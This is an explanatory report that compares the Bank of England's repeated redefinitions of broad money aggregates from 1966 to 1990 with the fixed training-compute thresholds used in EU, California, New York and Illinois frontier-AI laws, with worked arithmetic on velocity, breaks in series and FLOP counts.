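# Britain's Shifting Definitions of Broad Money and Fixed Compute Thresholds in Frontier AI Regulation

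## What monetary aggregates and compute thresholds measure

A monetary aggregate is a total of selected kinds of money and deposits that a central bank publishes as a measure of the money supply. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a law treats the model or its developer differently. From the 1970s to 1990, British authorities watched, targeted and repeatedly redefined aggregates of broad money, which counts savings and time deposits as well as cash and current accounts. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have written compute thresholds of either 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations into law.

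Monetary aggregates and training compute are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for ones that are harder to measure. A treasury worried about inflation wants to know how much spending is about to push up prices. Nothing measures that directly, so it uses bank deposits, which banks can count every month. A regulator worried about dangerous AI wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, preferably before the model is built, so it uses the number of operations in the training run. Developers can count these operations, and they can estimate the number before the run begins because they have to reserve the machines in advance.

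A proxy should be easy to count, but it is more important that it keeps tracking the thing it stands for as depositors and developers change what they do, sometimes in response to the rule itself (a danger economists call Goodhart's law). Officials in both fields have been fairly open about this difficulty. The Bank of England's *Composition of monetary and liquidity aggregates, and associated statistics* (December 1982) begins with the admission that there is "no single correct definition of money". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

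The proxies have different uses, though. Sterling M3 (£M3), the total of cash and sterling bank deposits, was a single figure for the whole economy, and ministers set target ranges for its growth. Misreading it could push interest rates the wrong way for everyone at once. A compute threshold determines which individual models carry extra duties, and nobody uses it to control the world's total training compute. It can err by imposing paperwork on the developer of a harmless model or by missing a dangerous model that falls below it.

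### Adding up money

The assets a household or firm might use to pay a bill can be ranked by convenience. Notes and coin come first, because anyone will accept them at once. Current accounts come next, then savings accounts that need a week's notice, then deposits locked up for two years or more. Government bonds are far down the ranking, because their owner can sell them on any working day, but at a price nobody knows in advance. A statistician builds a monetary aggregate by choosing part of this range and adding up the assets in it.

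The Bank of England's 1982 article went through 24 classes of asset in this way. According to its figures, the public held £10.6 billion in notes and coin at the end of March 1982. Private customers also had £17.8 billion in bank accounts that paid no interest and £7.9 billion in accounts that did, all of which they could withdraw without notice. These three items made up M1, a narrow aggregate of about £36 billion. Sterling M3 also included £48 billion of private time deposits and certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for money placed with a bank) and under £2 billion of public-sector deposits, for a total of about £86 billion.

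Sterling M3 (£M3) included deposits only at banks. Building societies, the mutual lenders where many British households kept their savings, held a further £38.8 billion in ordinary accounts alone. The Bank of England observed that, for some purposes, these accounts were like bank deposits that a customer could withdraw on demand. This sum, equal to 45 per cent of £M3, was excluded because of the type of institution that held it. PSL2 ("private sector liquidity"), a wider measure of the time, did include it, as does M4, which the Bank introduced in 1987 as part of a longer series of redefinitions.

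The other boundaries of an aggregate involve similar decisions, often made for practical reasons. Overseas residents' sterling deposits in Britain were equivalent to about a fifth of £M3, but the Bank left them out because they probably had little direct bearing on spending at home. It also left out unused overdrafts and credit-card limits, even though people spend from them, largely because suitable data did not exist. The Bank would have liked to sort time deposits finely by how long they had left to run, but its only regular breakdown split them at two years, a line that officials had originally drawn for credit control. According to the Bank of England's *Further details about M4 data*, the modern aggregate includes bonds and similar paper that banks and building societies issue for up to five years. The limit applies to the term at issue, so M4 includes a new five-year bond but excludes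 a six-year bond that is a week from repayment.

An asset can also become easier to cash in after statisticians have classified it. In March 1981 building societies had less than £1 billion in term shares (fixed-term savings) that a saver could cash in early. By September 1982 they had £7 billion, usually on three months' notice and with some loss of interest. PSL2 excluded term shares because they had been hard to cash in, and that reason was weakening while the definition stayed the same. The Bank of England judged that the penalty for early access was still significant, which is defensible, but another statistician could have judged the opposite.

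### Why a target needs predictable velocity

A total of deposits matters to inflation only through what people spend. Economists write the connection as

MV = PY

where M is the stock of money, P the price level and Y the volume of goods and services that the country produces in a year. PY is then annual national spending in pounds. V is velocity, annual national spending divided by the stock of money. Since V has no other definition than PY divided by M, the equation cannot turn out false, and for the same reason it predicts nothing. It becomes a guide to policy only when somebody can say in advance what V will be.

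Suppose a country has £100 billion of money and spends £300 billion a year, so that velocity is 3. The government wants spending to grow by 6 per cent, to £318 billion, which allows for 2 per cent more output and about 4 per cent inflation. If velocity stays at 3, that spending requires £106 billion of money, so the government can reach its goal by targeting 6 per cent growth in M.

Suppose banks now start to pay interest on accounts that used to pay none. People leave more money in them, and velocity falls to 2.8. With M on target at £106 billion, spending comes to £297 billion, a fall of about 1 per cent instead of the planned 6 per cent rise. Spending of £318 billion would have required nearly £114 billion of money, a growth rate of almost 14 per cent, which anyone watching the target would have taken for a disastrous overshoot.

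A target can work even if velocity changes. If everyone had known that velocity would drift down by 2 per cent a year, the government could have set a target of about 8 per cent and got the spending it wanted. The damage comes from a change that nobody foresaw, or that nobody can tell apart from a real surge in spending power while it is happening.

Each aggregate also has its own velocity. On the 1982 figures, £M3 was about 2.4 times the size of M1, so the velocity of M1 was about 2.4 times that of £M3, whatever the level of national spending. A customer who moves £1,000 from a current account to a seven-day deposit at the same bank lowers M1 but leaves £M3 unchanged, so the velocity of M1 rises even though spending has not changed. Which assets an aggregate includes therefore also determines which changes in people's habits affect it and its velocity.

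### Counting the operations in a training run

AI compute thresholds are expressed in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers use similar abbreviations for operations per second, but in this report FLOPs are a count of operations. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

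For each token in the training text, the computer first runs the model forwards to produce a prediction. That takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Six operations per parameter per token gives the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

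According to Meta, its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American ones. Training the same model with more than 10^26 operations would have required about 41 trillion tokens.

The European Commission accepts the formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for these P should count only the active ones. A developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours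 on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips reached half that peak, training compute was about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

Because the compute total multiplies parameters by tokens, it doesn't show whether a model is large or was trained on a lot of data. Quite different models can have similar totals, and a smaller model can have a higher total than a larger one. One model in the Commission's list has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, for 1.3 × 10^23 operations. The Commission considers combining size and data in one number an advantage, since it can then set one threshold instead of two.

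A model's compute total, like a monetary aggregate, depends on what one decides to include. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. If a developer has a model write 100 texts and keeps the best ten for training, the computation used to generate all 100 counts, unless the texts are publicly accessible. But when a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the computation that went into the larger model is not counted. Both choices are defensible, as is leaving building societies out of a monetary aggregate.

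The total excludes inference compute, the operations a trained model uses when it answers or acts. A dense model needs only the forward pass for this, or about two operations per parameter per token, so Llama 3.1 405B uses roughly 8 × 10^11 operations to write one token. After writing some 47 trillion tokens for its users, it would have used as much compute as its training did, with no effect on its legal status. A model that works through a hundred pages of reasoning before it replies may well solve harder problems than it could with a one-line answer. This takes a hundred times the inference compute or more, but the model's training compute does not change.

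Algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, plays roughly the role in AI that velocity plays for money. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If efficiency has tripled, a run of 4 × 10^24 operations achieves what would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 in the base year, but it is still under the European threshold of 10^25. On this reasoning, a fixed threshold marks a different level of capability each year, as a fixed money target meant a different level of spending once velocity had changed. The parallel needs testing, and one weakness is that efficiency is harder to measure than velocity. Anyone can calculate last year's velocity exactly from two published totals, but no statistical office publishes a total for capability, so researchers have to estimate efficiency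 from how models perform on particular tests.

### The thresholds in law

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the European Union had set a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which is still the figure in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force on 27 July 2026.

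Three states have since revived the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a "frontier model" in nearly identical words, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Britain has no such threshold, and Parliament has passed no statute on frontier models.

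| Law | Line | Status in December 2026 | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, a presumption that the provider can rebut | In force; the Commission has had power to fine since 2 August 2026 | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations, reduction of risks, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity |
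| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Law, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of oversight |
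| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Law, but takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement (from 2027) and pay for a yearly outside audit (from 2028) |

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to be one of them, so compute is evidence for the legal test and not the test itself. According to Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this is an initial threshold, and thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, supplemented by benchmarks.

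A provider that expects its model to exceed the compute threshold must notify the European Commission, if necessary before training has finished, and give a compute estimate that it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. It may argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk, and support this with actual or forecast test results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards do not support the argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks that its provider must keep managing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

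The compute threshold is fixed, but the Commission says outright that "the most advanced models" does not refer to a fixed level of capabilities. As the frontier advances, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations may fall well behind it but remain above the threshold, and its provider then has to argue that it should not be covered. The Commission has to find the very capable models that the threshold misses because they were trained with little compute.

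The Commission also combines a number with judgement at a lower threshold, when deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. It treats 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model qualifies. A model that only transcribes speech can exceed that figure tenfold and still not qualify, because it can do just one thing.

American state law leaves much less to judgement. In the three statutes, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model rather than a presumption that a developer can rebut, so a developer whose models all fall below it has no frontier model to report on. Frontier developers whose revenues, including those of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and have most of the duties. They must publish and comply with a framework that explains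 how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, it closely follows California's law, with additions on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight. Davis Polk, another law firm, says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Penalties for failing to publish or report reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it takes effect on the same date as New York's law,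 but many of the substantive duties begin in 2028. The strictest addition is Illinois's annual audit, in which an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on its framework and reports. The developer will have to publish the result with redactions.

Two hypothetical companies show how the filters combine. A start-up with $100 million of revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. A company with $10 billion of revenue, whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations, has no duties under any of the three Acts, whatever that model can do. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic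 risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

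## How Britain redefined broad money

A monetary aggregate can jump for three unrelated reasons. Statisticians may change the definition, for instance by excluding dollar deposits. An institution may move into or out of the existing definition, as when a savings society becomes a bank. Or people may move their money. Only in the third case has anyone done anything with a deposit, so only then might the jump be related to spending. Between 1966 and 1990 British broad money moved for all three reasons, sometimes in the same year.

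Statisticians call a jump caused by a new definition, or by a change in the institutions they count, a break in series. Topping and Bishop (1989) catalogued these breaks for the Bank of England in *Breaks in monetary series*. The Bank published both the level of each aggregate, the amount outstanding on a given day, and the flow, the change over a month or quarter. It tried to keep breaks out of the flow, usually by comparing only the banks that had reported at both ends of the period. If the change in the level differed from the flow, there had been a break. For M3, the main broad aggregate, the two matched exactly in only 31 of the 103 quarters from 1963 to 1988. Most of the gaps were tiny, and only two reached 1 per cent of the total.

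A break distorts growth rates even when the flow is clean. Suppose an aggregate of £70 billion grows by £0.7 billion a month, or 12 per cent over a year. Halfway through the year new institutions join it, bringing deposits of £7 billion that grow at the same pace. The year's flows total £8.8 billion, and the usual calculation divides them by the opening £70 billion, which gives 12.6 per cent. Statisticians can avoid this error by compounding monthly growth rates. But the new institutions' customers may behave differently from everyone else, and correcting for that requires more information. The Bank published no official series with the breaks smoothed out.

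### From "the money supply" to sterling M3

*Monetary aggregates in a changing environment* (Healey, Mann and colleagues, 1990) dates the first official estimates of the British money stock to 1966. The definition was broad, covering the notes and coin that people and firms held as well as UK residents' deposits in any currency at banks in Britain. The official notes to the statistics that year included the warning that "any definition of the money supply is arbitrary".

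The name M3 came four years later, in 1970, when the Bank of England introduced three measures of money and calculated quarterly figures back to 1963 (*Developments in UK banking and monetary statistics since the Radcliffe Report*, 1985). M1 was cash and the private sector's sterling current accounts. M2 added private time deposits at the "deposit banks", which statisticians still distinguished from other banks. M3 added all other sterling time deposits and UK residents' deposits in foreign currency.

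M2 lasted less than two years. In 1971 a reform named Competition and Credit Control put banks of different types on a more equal footing, and they began to compete for the same deposits. The Bank then dropped M2, because it no longer thought the distinction between deposit banks and other banks worth making. (It used the name again in 1982 for something quite different.)

The first large break in the M3 series came soon afterwards. In January 1972 the authorities recognised or confirmed five finance houses, firms that lent to people buying on instalments, as banks. Adding their deposits to M3 in the first quarter raised it by £409 million, or 2.1 per cent, although the depositors' claims on these companies had not changed.

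Sterling M3 (£M3), introduced in 1977, was M3 without the foreign-currency deposits, and it became the government's main monetary target. A dollar deposit is awkward in such a total because its sterling value rises whenever the pound falls. The devaluation of November 1967 alone added about £35 million to the sterling value of UK residents' foreign-currency accounts. The Bank kept publishing the wider M3 alongside £M3, so the change caused no break in either series. The exclusion became more important with time. By the end of 1988 UK residents other than banks had £34 billion of foreign-currency deposits at banks in Britain, when M4, the later aggregate of bank and building society deposits, stood at £357 billion.

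In September 1979 the Bank began publishing figures for liquid assets outside the banks. The "corset", a control on bank deposits, had encouraged companies to raise money by selling bills (short-term promises to pay) to investors who would otherwise have held deposits. Private sector liquidity, or PSL1, added these bills and some other liquid assets to the private sector's part of £M3. PSL2 also counted most building society accounts, including "shares", which were ordinary savings accounts whose holders were members of the society. The Bank first labelled the wider total "A+B(net)+C(net)+D(net)" and renamed it PSL2 a year later. These were new series, and £M3 itself did not change.

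### The savings banks join in 1981

In November 1981 the Bank replaced the "banking sector" with a wider "monetary sector". The new sector included all of the roughly 600 deposit-takers covered by the recognition and licensing system that the Banking Act 1979 had created. It also included the Trustee Savings Banks, which had been an arm of the state's National Savings movement at the start of the 1960s and were becoming ordinary high-street banks.

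According to Topping and Bishop, the change raised M3 (the 1987 name for the old £M3) by £7,437 million, or 10.1 per cent. Time deposits made up £5.1 billion of the increase, and most of the new deposits belonged to individuals. The Bank's later calculation of M4 for the same quarter has a break of the same amount, which was 5.9 per cent of the larger total. PSL2 rose by only 0.8 per cent, presumably because it already included most of the savings banks' deposits under another heading.

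The Bank could measure this break because banks filled in two sets of returns for mid-November, one on each basis. It could also have added the savings banks to earlier figures, since they had supplied statistics for years. Topping and Bishop doubted that this would have been right, because the savings banks had changed gradually and there was no exact moment when they became banks for the purposes of economic analysis. The Bank still needed a date for its statistics, and it used 1981.

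In July 1986 an MP asked the Treasury for every change in the definitions of the aggregates since June 1979. The answer, in Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, listed a single change to £M3, the removal of public sector deposits in 1984. The minister, Ian Stewart, explained that he had left out "changes in the practicalities of measuring the aggregates", such as the redefinition of the monetary sector. His list was accurate, since £M3 still meant cash and sterling deposits at banks, but anyone who used it to interpret the figures would have missed the 10 per cent jump caused by the redefinition.

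### Changing the terms of membership, 1982 to 1986

With the new M2 of June 1982, the Bank tried to define money by how people used it. It wanted a total that followed everyday purchases more closely than £M3 did and reacted less than M1 to differences in interest rates. M2 therefore included cash, along with bank and building society deposits that customers could make payments from or that were under £100,000 with less than a month to run.

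This avoided the institutional boundary but made M2 depend on the terms of accounts. A society that shortened the notice period on an account could bring the whole balance into M2 without any saver moving money. The Bank treated some of these reclassifications as breaks in the series and others as real growth, depending on whether depositors had to do something to get the new terms. One reclassification in March 1988 changed M2 by about 0.8 per cent. The £100,000 limit also became tighter as prices rose. Healey and colleagues put the rise in retail prices between 1982 and 1990 at 45 per cent, so by 1990 the limit was worth about £69,000 in 1982 money. Raising it in line with prices every year would have been expensive for the banks and societies that had to sort their accounts.

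In March 1984 the Bank removed public sector deposits from £M3. These deposits were a small part of the total, swung widely from month to month and, in the Bank's view, had no influence on the economy. The Bank had the data to recalculate earlier figures on the new basis, so the published series shows no jump.

However, the new definition created a boundary between public and private owners of deposits. British Telecom had £426 million in the bank when the government privatised it in November 1984, and British Gas had £800 million when it was privatised in December 1986. In each case the money entered the aggregate because the depositor had changed owners. If public sector deposits had still counted, the total would have included these balances both before and after the sale.

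In June 1986 the Bank stopped excluding building society term shares from PSL2. It had set the boundary at one year, which in 1979 fell in a wide gap between short-term savings and term shares, which ran for several years. Building societies filled the gap during the early 1980s by offering shorter terms and early withdrawal. The new PSL2 included all term shares, deposits under a regular savings scheme (Save As You Earn) and bank deposits with an original term of more than two years. The Bank first calculated the old and new versions side by side for two years, and later extended the new one back to 1963.

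| Date | Event | Break in M3 | Break in M4 | Break in M5 (formerly PSL2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1972 | Five finance houses become banks | +2.1% | +1.3% | +1.0% |
| Late 1981 | Savings banks and licensed deposit-takers join | +10.1% | +5.9% | +0.8% |
| Late 1984 | British Telecom privatised; a few banks join or leave | +0.4% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| Late 1986 | British Gas privatised; a few banks join or leave | +0.7% | +0.4% | +0.6% |
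| July 1989 | Abbey National becomes a bank | about +11% | none | none |

All five events in the table changed the institutions inside the aggregate or the status of depositors. The table omits the redefinitions of 1984 and 1986 because the Bank could apply them to the earlier figures. A change of definition can therefore disrupt a series less than a change in the institutions, if statisticians already have the data for both versions.

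### Banks and building societies become rivals

While the Bank was adjusting its definitions, banks and building societies were becoming more alike. Building societies took savings and lent them to house buyers. They set interest rates through a cartel, and when they ran short of money to lend, they made borrowers wait. Banks offered current accounts and served businesses, but a succession of official controls limited their growth until 1980. While these differences lasted, it made some sense to count bank deposits as money but not building society accounts.

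The Bank of England's *Measures of broad money* (May 1987) describes how the division broke down. Banks moved into mortgage lending once they were free of the controls. Their share of outstanding mortgage debt rose from 5.3 per cent in 1979 to 14.1 per cent in 1982, and at one point they made up to 40 per cent of new loans. The societies could no longer keep borrowers waiting, so their cartel came under strain and they had to compete for savings. They offered higher interest and easier withdrawal, and some added cheque books and cash machines. From 1983 the larger societies could also borrow in the wholesale money markets, as banks did, and by 1986 they were raising about 40 per cent of their new funds that way.

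In 1970 banks and building societies each held 37.6 per cent of the public's liquid savings, and National Savings held the rest. By 1984 the societies had 51.7 per cent and the banks 32.3 per cent. The banks responded in 1985 with high-interest accounts of their own, some with cheque books. Their interest-bearing retail deposits, which had been growing by an average of under £2 billion a year, grew by £5 billion in 1985 and about £7 billion in 1986. The Bank of England thought some of this money probably came from the societies but could not tell how much, because customers were also moving money between accounts at the same bank.

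The Building Societies Act 1986, which came into effect early in 1987, gave the societies new freedoms but still limited how much they could raise in the wholesale markets. It also allowed a society to become a bank. Banks and building societies now both offered cheque books, cash machines and market interest rates, so whether an account counted in £M3 depended almost entirely on the legal form of the institution rather than on what the customer could do with the account.

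The choice of measure mattered because £M3 and M4 rarely grew at the same pace. From 1975 to 1978 £M3 grew by an average of 9.2 per cent a year, while M4, as the Bank later calculated it, grew by 13.2 per cent. In 1982 the figures were 8.9 and 11.9 per cent. By 1986 £M3 was growing faster, at 18.0 per cent compared with 15.2 per cent for M4.

In May 1987 the Bank introduced M4, which counts cash and the private sector's sterling deposits at banks and building societies. It stopped publishing PSL1 and renamed PSL2 as M5, £M3 as M3, and the existing M3, which included foreign currency, as M3c. Two years later an MP still asked for the growth of "sterling M3" since 1979, and a minister explained that it was now called M3 (Hansard, 1989).

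The Bank of England did not claim that M4 had solved the problem. It still held, as it had in 1982, that no definition was the single correct one, and it expected new financial products to undermine any boundary it chose. Some of the distinctions it cited in M5 were close to absurd. M5 counted a company's bill if a bank had guaranteed it by "accepting" it, but left out commercial paper, another kind of short-term company debt, even with a bank's guarantee. It also counted one type of National Savings account but excluded old savings certificates that were hardly different. M4 was simpler than M5 and easier to match against the loans that banks and building societies made. It also made switches between the two kinds of institution less important, though how much less depends on what the societies do.

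### Moving £100 from a society to a bank

Suppose a saver closes a building society account containing £100 and puts the money in a bank. It seems obvious that £M3 should rise by £100, since it counts the bank deposit and not the society account. But a building society also has an account at a bank, from which it pays savers who leave. £M3 treats the society as an ordinary private customer, so it includes that balance too. M4 leaves it out, to avoid counting the same savings twice. In the Bank's definition,

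M4 = £M3 + private sector deposits at building societies − building societies' own bank deposits and cash

When the society pays out, the saver's bank deposit rises by £100 and the society's falls by £100, so £M3 does not change. M4 does not change either, because it adds deposits at societies to £M3 and subtracts the societies' own bank balances, and both have fallen by £100.

The society now has £100 less in the bank than it wants, and the effect on the aggregates depends on how it makes up the shortfall. If it sells £100 of government bonds to a bank, the bank pays by crediting the society's account. This creates a new deposit, so £M3 rises by £100 and M4 does not change. The result is the same if a bank takes over one of the society's mortgages. If the society instead sells the bonds to a pension fund, the fund pays from its own bank deposit. £M3 then does not change, but M4 falls by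 £100 because the fund has exchanged money for bonds.

| How the society responds | Saver's bank deposit | Society's bank balance | Pension fund's bank deposit | £M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a lower bank balance | +100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells bonds to a bank | +100 | 0 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Sells bonds to a pension fund | +100 | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The saver does the same thing in all three rows, so switching between building societies and banks could inflate £M3 only if the societies rebuilt their balances in a way that created new bank deposits. The Bank of England believed that switching had inflated £M3 in the mid-1980s.

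A society could also raise £M3 by selling bonds to a bank and leaving the proceeds on deposit, even if no saver moved any money. Something like this happened in 1985 and 1986, when building societies added £3.1 billion and then £1.5 billion to their cash and bank deposits. In 1986 they also cut their holdings of government bonds by £2.1 billion. Changes in tax and interest rates had made bank deposits more attractive to them. The Bank of England calculated that this shift alone had added about 3 per cent to the gap between the growth of £M3 and that of M5 since early 1985. It was a real change in behaviour, but by a few building society treasurers rather than by millions of households with more money to spend.

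### Abbey National and the end of M3

On 12 July 1989 the Abbey National Building Society became a public limited company and so became a bank. At the end of 1988 it had assets of £32 billion, out of £190 billion for all building societies. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1989) describes how the conversion affected the statistics and gives the figures for the end of June, the last on the old basis.

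At that date M3 stood at £245.5 billion. M4 excludes the £19.9 billion of M3 that building societies held, which leaves £225.6 billion. It adds the private sector's £160.8 billion of building society shares and deposits and £3.6 billion of building society certificates and time deposits, for a total of £390.0 billion. The Bank's published figure was £389.9 billion because of rounding.

When Abbey converted, its customers' savings became bank deposits, which M3 counts. Abbey's own balances at other banks dropped out of M3, because M3 had included them while Abbey was a customer but leaves out what banks hold with one another. The Bank estimated that M3 rose by a net 11 per cent or so, or £27 billion. To see why M4 did not change, suppose that Abbey's customers had £30 billion with it in shares and deposits and that Abbey had £3 billion in M3 assets.

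| £ billion | June 1989, Abbey a society | Same day, Abbey a bank (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| M3 | 245.5 | 272.5 |
| less societies' own holdings of M3 | −19.9 | −16.9 |
| plus society shares and deposits | +160.8 | +130.8 |
| plus society certificates and time deposits | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| M4 | 390.0 | 390.0 |

M3 gained the £30 billion and lost the £3 billion, so it grew by more in one day than it had in the previous six months, even though no saver had to move any money. Neither amount changed M4, whatever its size, because each was subtracted from one line of the M4 calculation and added to another.

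The Bank of England routinely adjusted for breaks and could have kept this one out of the monthly flow. Instead it stopped publishing M3, along with M1 and M3c, which had the same problem. It expected the break in M3 to be the largest ever recorded, and there would be more if other societies followed Abbey. Removing the jump would not have made M3 before July comparable with M3 afterwards, since the later series would include millions of mortgage-society savers with their own habits. The Bank wrote that "there is no statistical technique which can be applied to solve this problem". Yet it had kept publishing M3 after a break of almost the same size in 1981. One difference is that in 1989 the Bank already had M4, with figures back to 1963, and could do without M3.

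A count of training compute could have a similar weakness, although no source draws the comparison. The European Commission exempts publicly accessible texts when it counts the operations used to generate training data. Two identical models could therefore have different totals, and fall on different sides of a threshold, depending on whether somebody had put the texts online. As with Abbey's conversion, the classification would change without any change in what concerns the regulator. The effect depends on how many operations a developer could reclassify, and 11 per cent would matter only for a model already close to the threshold.

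### The 1990 review and M4ex

Abbey's conversion prompted the Bank to review all its aggregates except M0, a narrow measure consisting mostly of cash. In the resulting discussion paper, published in March 1990, Healey and colleagues classified past redefinitions by what had changed: who issued the asset, who held it, its currency or its terms. Changes in terms had been the hardest to handle because competing institutions kept adding services to every kind of account. By then just over 70 per cent of the public's sterling time deposits at banks had less than eight days to run, so even the old distinction between current accounts and time deposits had lost much of its meaning.

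While Healey and colleagues were writing their paper, the 1990 Budget announced Tax-Exempt Special Savings Accounts, which rewarded people for leaving their money untouched. M4 would include these deposits even though their owners did not intend to spend them soon. Healey and colleagues considered excluding them "by statistical fiat" but decided against it, partly because M4 already contained plenty of long-term savings that could not be identified so easily. They preferred to keep the definition and publish figures for the new accounts separately, so that users could subtract them.

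The Bank sent out about 1,000 copies of the paper and received 14 replies. The Bank of England's *Definitions of the monetary aggregates* (1990) reports that the Bank left M4 unchanged. The Bank decided to trim M2 slightly so that M4 would include all of it, and to stop publishing M5, M4c (the successor to M3c) and the part of M1 that paid no interest. M5 had rarely behaved differently from M4 except in the corset years, and by June 1989 M4 made up 96 per cent of it. In place of M5, the Bank planned to publish separate figures for a range of liquid assets, without a total.

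The 1990 paper also described a difficulty with M4 that later recurred on a larger scale. About half the banks in the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man had chosen to follow the Bank's monetary control arrangements, and the statistics treated them as British banks. The others counted as ordinary financial companies, so M4 included their deposits in Britain. At the end of 1989, these other banks had £7.0 billion in sterling with British banks, and Britain's own private sector had £6.4 billion in sterling with them. If they had opted in, M4 would have lost the £7.0 billion, which would have become lending between banks, and gained the £6.4 billion. The paper considered the sums too small to justify a change.

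By the 2000s the equivalent sums were no longer small. Suppose one bank lends another £100 million directly. M4 does not change, because neither bank is part of the public. Now suppose the first bank lends the money to a clearing house, which is not a bank, and the clearing house deposits it with the second bank. M4 rises by £100 million, although the two banks have done much the same business. Companies that banks set up to hold bundles of mortgages can have a similar effect.

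In 2009 the Bank of England began to publish M4ex, which is M4 without the deposits of "intermediate other financial corporations". These firms mainly pass money between banks or provide related services. They include clearing houses, bank holding companies, non-bank lenders and the vehicles that hold bundled loans. M4ex still includes the deposits of households, ordinary companies, insurers and pension funds. The Bank also continued to publish M4.

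## Why broad money stopped guiding policy

The Bank of England could correct a break in series once it knew the size of the break. But it could not adjust for a fall in velocity, when people and firms hold more money for each pound they spend, because it could not tell in advance how far velocity would fall. The velocity of broad money mostly rose from the end of the war until 1979, but it fell sharply between 1971 and 1973, which led to Goodhart's law. After 1980 it fell year after year, which ended Britain's targets for broad money.

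### The 1971 reform of bank competition

From 1939 to 1971 British governments restrained bank lending mainly with ceilings on how much each bank could lend. The big high-street banks also ran a cartel that fixed interest rates on deposits and loans. Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968, recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that his colleagues thought the ceilings were harmful and became less effective each year, because borrowers found lenders that the ceilings did not cover.

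The Bank needed another way to control money, and Goodhart's research seemed to offer one. A demand-for-money function is an equation that predicts how much money people want to hold, given interest rates and their incomes. In 1970 Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett reported that these equations had been fairly stable in Britain for both narrow and broad money. If they stayed stable, the Bank could work out the interest rate that would produce the money growth it wanted, and would not need ceilings.

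The reform of September 1971, Competition and Credit Control, abolished both the ceilings and the cartel. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, describes three internal papers from 1969 that gave the same warning. If the Bank removed both restraints together, it should keep the power to stop banks from bidding against one another for deposits, or interest rates might spiral. The reform included no general limit on such bidding.

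The equations soon had a practical test. The government wanted the economy to grow by 5 per cent in 1972–73, and the Bank calculated that M3 would have to grow by about 20 per cent for this to happen without a significant rise in interest rates. According to *The 1981 Budget*, a history of policy in these years, officials turned the forecast into an unpublished target. M3 grew by 27 per cent. It had risen by 72 per cent by December 1973, when the government in effect abandoned the policy. Inflation passed 25 per cent in 1975.

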